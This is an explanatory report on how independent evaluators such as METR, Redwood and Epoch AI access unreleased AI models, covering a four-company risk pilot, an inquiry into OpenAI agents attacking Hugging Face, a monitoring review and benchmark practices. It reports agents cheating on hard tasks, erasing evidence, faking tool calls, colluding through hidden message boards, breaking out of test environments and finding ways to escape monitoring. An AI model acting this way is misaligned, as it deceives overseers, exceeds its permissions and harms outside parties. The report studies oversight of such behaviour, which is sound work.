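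These terms gave METR more independence than it had when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, because Anthropic could veto those reviews. METR claimed in its announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, that the participants "had no editorial control". This is true of METR's conclusions, but each company still decided which of its own secrets became public.

METR published its report nine weeks after the assessment ended, so it was already somewhat out of date. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, that length would have grown by more than 40% in those nine weeks.

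### Whether METR had the strongest models

METR's findings apply to the companies' best models only if the companies handed those models over. METR reports that they did, but its executive summary does not explain how it checked.

Even an honest company may find it hard to meet this condition for a month. Anthropic gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days into the assessment, so its strongest internal model probably changed partway through. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. However, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) noted that METR does not say whether the four-company exercise included this model.

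An evaluator can reduce the doubt by asking for a dated list of every recent model, including those the company does not plan to release, and comparing it with usage records and staff interviews. If employees do their hardest work with a model missing from the list, the evaluator has a good chance of noticing. METR received similar information from Anthropic later in the year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the information covered three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

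### The gap between internal and public models

METR tested public models as well as the internal ones for the May report. The report's executive summary describes what "agents" could do in general and gives no figure for the gap between a company's internal and public models.

METR would have struggled to get a precise figure from its standard tests anyway. It estimated that the early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite would take a human 16 hours or more. Two models that can both do nearly every task will get similar scores even if one is much stronger. METR thought it could still use the suite to identify a model far more capable than the best public ones, so the tests would probably have revealed a very large gap.

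A clearer comparison came in November 2026, but only for Anthropic. The company, which has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card that its progress had accelerated 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR added data on unreleased models and found that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

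Over a year, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is about two and a half months of progress at the old rate, or five to six weeks at the new one. This is only a rough guide to the capability gap, because both figures describe trends across several models. The confidence interval includes 1.7, so the internal models may not have been improving any faster than the trend in public models.

The extra data still changed how some readers saw the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argued that the internal models ruled out a single jump at Mythos with otherwise steady progress, a pattern that someone looking only at public models could see. METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify.

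Anthropic's staff reported a much larger difference. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence of the company's overall speed, partly because respondents put little effort into them.

### What the agents could and could not do

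For the May report, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

The agents did best when they could easily check their progress, for example when they rebuilt a program, looked for security flaws or made code run faster. 80,000 Hours reported that the strongest models completed almost all of METR's software engineering tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR created with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed versions of this task that would take a human weeks.

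The models did much worse when they could not try something, get a clear result and improve on it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of its four runs. Opus 4.7 is a public model, so this result illustrates the weakness but does not measure it in internal models.

METR also tested whether internal models could recognise a good plan for acting against their developer. The METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring wrote 16 strategies that would work and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling them apart. However, the test could miss a modest ability because it has only 32 strategies. If a model judges each strategy once, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

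METR had more examples of motive. Its report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents came from system cards and other public documents, private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) described one in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase the evidence.

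Agents cheated most on the hardest tasks. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The 44 incidents cannot be used to estimate an overall rate, because METR collected them from sources that differed in their number of runs and reporting standards. METR concluded that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

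The companies' information mattered most for judging whether monitoring could work. METR found that the most advanced models had to reason in writing to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. It tested models on four benchmarks without letting them reason first, and it obtained details of their architecture. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could have made the reasoning a poor guide to what the model was doing. An outsider with access to a model can repeat the benchmark tests but must rely on the company for details of the architecture and training history.

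METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected the danger to grow substantially in the following months.

### The compromises METR made

METR listed the project's limitations in a footnote to its executive summary. The most important is that each company could leave the project for any reason, without the public being told, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR prepared the private reports before that approval, so a company could have seen an unfavourable assessment and then withdrawn.

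None of the four companies left, but readers cannot tell whether there was once a fifth. METR names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but gives no date and does not link Amazon to the May report, so the mention is not evidence that Amazon withdrew. If METR had announced the participants at the start, a company would still have been free to leave, but outsiders would have noticed.

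The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. The report does not mark the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR states in the report that, apart from the marked redactions, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. A reader could easily take this to mean that the companies removed very little.

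In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. That standard is reasonable for any claim, but METR describes applying it to claims that would embarrass a company and does not say whether it also applied it to weak claims in a company's favour. If it did not, the report makes the companies look slightly better than the evidence justifies.

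METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A ranking could have discouraged the lowest-ranked company from taking part again. But a government deciding which company to inspect first would want that comparison, and so might an employee deciding where to work.

METR says it made these choices because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. No law required the companies to let METR in, so it did need their cooperation. This affected how METR handled redactions as well as the contract, because it set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. METR says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

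### Do the conclusions stand?

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these compromises. The redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning, but they are not a strong reason to doubt its conclusions, because METR saw the information before the companies removed it from the public version. Evidence that the companies never showed METR is a bigger concern.

The finding that agents could start a small rogue deployment holds up well even if companies withheld evidence. A company that wanted to look safe would have held back incidents or signs of weak monitoring, and those would have strengthened the finding. So would the unflattering claims METR dropped. METR's own tests also showed that agents had the necessary technical skills and would cheat.

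The finding that agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment needs more caution, because an undisclosed incident or a stronger model could have weakened it. But it rests partly on METR's own tests, in which agents made obvious mistakes and chose poor strategies. Those tests are convincing for the models METR received.

The evidence on safeguards was uneven because a METR researcher had tested monitoring from inside Anthropic, while METR did no equivalent testing at the other three companies and relied more on what they told it. A limit that applies to all four companies has to hold at the one with the weakest security, but METR avoided comparisons, so readers cannot tell which company that was or how good the evidence about it is.

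Later events fit METR's warning that the risk would rise quickly. In July, two months after publication, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face. METR may still have been right about the agents of February and March, but the break-in shows how soon a reassuring conclusion about internal models can go out of date.

### The second round

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, but had not listed a second round with several companies as of 23 November. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* listed only one later exercise, dated August to October 2026. Those dates match METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which involved no other company. The terms for a second round are not public.

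The assessment at Anthropic was longer than the pilot and focused on a narrower question. METR stated the assessment's terms in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published at the same time.

| | Four-company pilot | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
| Main question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | How much is AI accelerating Anthropic's progress? |
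| Access | Best internal models, raw chains of thought, non-public information | Data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, staff interviews |
| Company's control | Could redact or anonymise its non-public information | Could redact non-public information |
| What METR could tell readers about redactions | Noted them if highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
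| Silent exit | Yes | Not reported |
| Time from end of work to publication | Nine weeks | One week |

These terms did not apply to all of METR's work at Anthropic that autumn. Anthropic could still veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had agreed to write before the company announced its new arrangements for evaluators.

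METR concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very unsure of that number.

Readers can check little of this. Infobae reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates, and that METR's researchers disagreed on some points.

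The forecast is the hardest part to assess. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and was not confident in this conclusion. As thezvi pointed out, Anthropic had redacted the analysis of those obstacles.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic could still let a second evaluator or a regulator bound by confidentiality see the redacted details and check METR's reasoning.

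The pilot's question was easier to answer in public because METR could say that agents made poor plans without revealing how a company trained them. METR could hardly explain why Anthropic's research was accelerating without discussing the company's methods. Any company that agrees to a similar study will probably want to redact just as much.

METR now offers developers separate assessments of internal incidents and training, of whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and of how much AI is accelerating progress. Its published lists include later projects at Anthropic and OpenAI but none at Google or Meta. For those two companies, the public has only METR's findings from February and March, which METR expected to become outdated quickly.

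## Investigating incidents and safeguards inside a developer

Ten weeks after METR published its report on agents at four companies, it began investigating what a group of OpenAI's agents had done. Such an investigation relies on logs, code and what employees know about a past event, whereas evaluators testing a model produce the evidence by running it and can run it again if a result looks odd. The developer holds all the evidence in an investigation and decides what to hand over and when. Evaluators may not know the developer's systems well enough to ask for what is missing.

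At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research carried out an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face and a review of the company's internal monitoring.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages while taking a cybersecurity benchmark. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR reconstructed these events.

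On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents hid their actions. Six resembled questions in METR's general plan for investigating incidents, published a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out three topics from METR's plan: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

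OpenAI also limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could therefore describe the attack in detail, but not where the behaviour came from or where it ended.

The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen them and learned on a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, that staff had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for reconstructing a break-in but are a poor basis for estimating what share of the agents joined in, because those that did are overrepresented.

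After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back on 15 and 16 August and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts, so the investigators had access to less than a quarter of the final collection during their first four days. They had also taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, a mistake that a report written after two days could easily have contained. They learned only on the third visit that the name usually meant a particular agent, which had assigned work to hundreds of others.

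METR then checked how complete the new set was. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this, it estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With only 100 messages, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Even so, this is much better evidence than a developer's assurance that it has handed over everything. Other evaluators can use the same method whenever two systems have recorded the same events.

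The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. Deactivating and encrypting the model was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments to see whether the model would behave the same way again.

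The data arrived late, but not necessarily because OpenAI was reluctant to share it. The company's own investigation was still under way, and nine of its researchers talked to the team in some depth. METR praised the company for involving outsiders so early and for sharing more when asked.

### Delegating the reading to AI agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was three million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one transcript and nearly a century of full-time work to read all 1,300. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). The team gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages by hand.

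OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of computing for free. During the inquiry, it raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. On the same assumption about length, one pass through every transcript would take about ten minutes at the higher limit and more than an hour and a half at the lower one. The model's cyber classifiers interfered with the analysis until OpenAI let the team work without them. An evaluator with only two days on site should settle usage limits and filters in advance, since they determine how much of the evidence it can examine.

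The AI agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

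Using GPT-5.6 Sol created another problem because the same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that its summaries tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent they described. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocuous description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. A rival company's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI was very unlikely to agree to send its raw chains of thought to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines could have rechecked a sample without exposing the chains of thought.

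The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, they had faked tool calls, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases METR found were small tests, though more skilful fakes would have been harder to detect. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages. Investigators of a similar incident should ask for the earliest surviving copy of each log, preferably one stored where the agents could not reach it.

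### Redactions in the Hugging Face report

The agreement allowed METR to describe the general scope and terms of its work, and allowed OpenAI to redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers have to accept METR's interpretation of the paraphrased passages, even though exact wording matters for questions such as whether an agent knew it was breaking the rules. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

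METR stated on the report's first page that, apart from the redactions it had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Reuters noted that METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers can see from a marked redaction where to be careful, but they cannot see a change of emphasis. METR could have published a list of the significant changes OpenAI had requested.

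OpenAI published its own account of the attack, based partly on METR's work. METR did not see that account in advance and had no mandate to check it. Where OpenAI and METR agree, readers should not count them as two independent sources.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and a law to compel it after severe incidents if companies don't volunteer it. The complaint about the terms is fair, although OpenAI did extend the inquiry when the investigators needed more data. Legal powers would help most when a company refuses such an extension. While METR could only ask for records, California's attorney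 general, who is suing OpenAI over the attack, can demand them.

### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI to review the system that monitors the company's internal agents. CNA reported that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

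Someone who reads a monitor's code may find actions that the monitor would never record and that would therefore be missing from its logs. The researchers found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including ways for agents to escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

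OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish nothing more detailed, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. The two organizations also had no right to disclose redactions independently, as they had been able to do in some earlier evaluations. Readers therefore cannot tell from the summary whether OpenAI removed anything, including the worst finding.

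OpenAI had good reason not to reveal working attacks, at least until it had fixed the flaws. But the evaluators could have said, without helping an attacker, whether any redaction affected their conclusions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, and OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo and Transluce allow such statements.

The delay also made the summary less useful. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. By late October, readers could learn that the system had serious flaws in the summer, but not how well it worked now that it had changed.

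### Three dismissals

On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that reports had not identified the information or the organisation, and that the Wall Street Journal had not linked the dismissals to the Hugging Face inquiry.

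A week later the researchers gave their own accounts, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that nobody explained what he had done wrong or when, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups now had reason to fear for their jobs.

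OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in an open letter to its board members and safety committees. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors. It gave no details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

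Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, because OpenAI denied punishing anyone for safety concerns but did not deny that contact with evaluators was at issue. An employee whose job is to talk to evaluators can still share something the rules forbid. To judge whether these three employees did, an outsider would need to know the rules and what the three shared.

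Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR in November, but for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### What employees can safely tell an evaluator

The dismissals could make investigations harder even if OpenAI was justified. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is a second-hand account from someone in dispute with the company. Still, employees have an obvious reason to say less when they know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information but don't know which information it was.

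The Hugging Face inquiry shows how that could hinder evaluators. METR needed OpenAI's staff to explain how they had selected the first transcripts. If an employee were asked this at noon on the first day of a two-day visit and took a day to consult a lawyer before answering, the evaluators would have only the last afternoon left. A more nervous employee might answer only the literal question and never mention that a fuller set of transcripts exists, and the evaluators might not realise that anything was missing.

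A written rule on what employees may share would help most. Anthropic's rule, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), lets staff speak to METR's team as they would to a colleague, with three exceptions. The list is short enough for employees to check whether they may answer a question. The rule also fits the aim, stated in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

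The contract should name a person who can rule within hours on any questions that are still unclear and record the answers. An employee who follows such a ruling should be safe from discipline. An honest mistake also does less harm here than an ordinary leak, because the company can require the evaluators, who have signed an NDA, to keep the information secret. OpenAI said it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and it could write that promise into its agreements with evaluators. It could still dismiss someone who deliberately gave them information on the excluded list.

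A contract could also require a company that removes the evaluators' main contact to explain the decision to a board committee, and could give the evaluators the right to report the change publicly. The evaluators' open letter in September called for protection from retaliation. To help in a case like this one, that protection would have to cover the developer's employees as well as the evaluators.

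Whistleblower law gives little protection to employees who talk to outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. An employee who answers METR's questions therefore depends mainly on company policy for protection, even when the company invited METR in. Lawmakers could extend the law to cover reports to evaluators that have signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer. That would protect employees without letting them publish trade secrets.

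### METR's proposals and the two cases

In its July plan for investigating incidents, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. For a deeper study, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR accepted that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner, and the Hugging Face inquiry was of this narrower kind.

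In October, METR described the three broader assessments that it now offers developers. The alignment assessment would cover much of what the Hugging Face inquiry left out, because it would examine whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. Another looks at how much AI is speeding up a developer's progress, which neither exercise at OpenAI addressed.

According to Mother Jones, METR would ideally see as much of the code and infrastructure for its experiments on unreleased models as a staff member working on the same problems would, including the training code and the software for running simulations. Its other October conditions included private interviews with staff and timely publication.

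| METR's October proposal | Hugging Face inquiry | Monitoring review |
|---|---|---|
| Study incidents and the effects of training | Partly: one incident, with training excluded | No |
| Test whether agents could do serious harm unnoticed | No | Partly: researchers looked for flaws in the monitoring |
| Employee-like access to code and infrastructure | No: OpenAI supplied data on request | Partly: code and documentation, with escorts |
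| Private staff interviews | Nine researchers; privacy not reported | Some technical staff; privacy not reported |
| Timely publication | Yes: ten days after the last visit | Doubtful: ten weeks after the work ended |

Neither exercise would have met all of METR's conditions, but together they show that OpenAI could have met more of them. During the two weeks when the exercises overlapped, OpenAI was letting outsiders read its internal code under supervision, while the Hugging Face team had to ask for each new set of data. If OpenAI had let that team search the incident logs under similar supervision, METR might have found the missing transcripts on its first visit, though logs from a live security incident may need tighter protection than a monitor's code.

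METR has also been investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic has since given METR employee-level access and told its staff what they may share. If those terms apply to this investigation, METR can search for relevant records itself and ask employees about them.

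## Benchmark makers, scientists and early customers

Many outsiders use unreleased models for purposes other than assessing their safety. Benchmark makers publish scores and scientists publish results, while early customers publish much less. The public may therefore hear about a new model from benchmark makers or scientists before any safety report appears.

### Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath

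In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, without naming the company that had commissioned it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems, owned them, and could read most of the solutions.

The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company. Epoch asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI gave permission only ahead of its o3 announcement in December. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but explained who owned the problems and who could see them only after contributors and researchers had raised concerns.

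The contract caused only part of the secrecy. It allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, yet many did not know. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. If they had known, some might have refused to write problems that could help a developer improve its models.

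Readers also needed to know about the arrangement to judge the FrontierMath score that OpenAI reported for o3. AINews quoted Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed the score but said Epoch could not vouch for it before finishing an independent test. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

Epoch's main safeguard was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much worse on these than on the rest, it had probably benefited from seeing the answers. But with only 50 problems, a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would score between 13% and 37% in about 95% of tests, so the comparison could reveal heavy training on the answers but not a modest advantage. For Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch held back 20 of 48 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. With 20 problems, the range widens to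 6–44%.

In 2025, Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and name the funders at release. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its larger projects with developers, including two more with OpenAI on FrontierMath in 2026. Epoch still works for a company whose models it tests, but readers can now take this into account.

### The o3 preview and the released o3

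OpenAI's December announcement also included results from ARC Prize. OpenAI chose two levels of computing power, and ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at each level. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

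| Model | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle, 33.5 million tokens in total | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle, 5.7 billion tokens in total | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53%, with 7 missing answers counted as wrong |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High reasoning | No official score |

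ARC Prize was fairly open about the December test. It published the number of samples and tokens, and estimated the cost. At the prices it now uses, the smaller run cost $2,680 and the larger one $456,000. It also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and that ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

Readers in December could not have known how much the product would differ from the preview. OpenAI later told ARC Prize that customers would get less computing than the preview had used. It had also tuned the released model for chat, added the ability to process images and stopped training directly on the puzzles. Several of these changes could have lowered the score, so the drop from 75.7% to 53% does not measure the effect of any one of them.

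At the high setting, the released model might have come closer to the preview, but it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. About 30 of those were right, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more likely to be correct.

The December scores were good evidence of what OpenAI could achieve with one system and a large budget, but they were of little use for predicting what customers would get four months later.

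A similar problem arose with GPT-6 Astra, but this time the difference was in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra scored 63% on the newer ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The more powerful one also uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks, according to ARC Prize, which reports the two results separately. OpenAI used the higher figure in the introduction to its launch post. The higher figure is relevant to customers who get the same features, but the lower one is better for comparing different companies' models.

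### Current rules for unreleased models

ARC Prize now signs confidentiality agreements with developers where necessary and prohibits them from keeping its test puzzles. It caps the cost of each run at $10,000, which would rule out a repeat of the larger o3 test. It publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days after the model's release, and sponsors cannot impose a longer delay.

But the 30 days never start if the developer never releases the model. If ARC Prize had tested GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI shelved it, this rule would not have set a deadline for publishing the score.

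Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, is stricter about the tested model matching the product. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants an early place on the leaderboard must confirm in writing that the tested model and the product are identical, and must promise public access within two weeks of the score's release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs, so the o3 preview's score would not have stayed there.

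Developers can also test several versions on Arena under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. If a company tries ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will probably be too high, because luck helped that version come first. Arena corrects for this by treating the score as preliminary until users have cast enough new votes after the release, but the public does not learn how the other nine versions scored.

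For benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI reports results only for models it can test, which excludes models developers use only internally. In 2025, Sevilla was unsure whether Epoch should test models before release, because a nondisclosure agreement might stop it from sharing what it learned. The next year, Epoch tested a pre-release version of Astra and published the model's failures as well as its successes.

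### Astra and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that others are still trying to solve. Thomas Bloom, who runs an online catalogue of them, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. According to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. The announcement does not describe the terms on which OpenAI gave Epoch early access.

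The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch's checker also confirmed that each model had proved or disproved the original statement without changing a definition to make the problem easier. This makes a false success very unlikely, but some correct ideas may have counted as failures because they were hard to write in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

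OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch tested the model, so Epoch's software measured spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts had actually used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, recalculated the costs and removed one solution that had cost $405. They could not correct for how Astra had paced its work, because it had relied on a budget tool that showed too much money left. A developer could prevent this error by giving the evaluator the planned prices in confidence.

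Epoch also ran Astra outside the benchmark's rules, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. The cheapest successful attempts at those five problems cost a total of about $1,600. If Epoch had published only those attempts, the solutions would have appeared to cost about 1/140 of the actual total.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

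Developers often publish mathematical results in this way. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that companies announce successes and not failures. He also said they often leave out the cost and that it is unclear how much human mathematicians helped.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, calling them "a selection" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) understood this as a limit for each problem, though OpenAI's wording suggests a total. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. Without that number, mathematicians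 cannot work out from either reading of the $2,000 what it would cost to try the model on a new problem.

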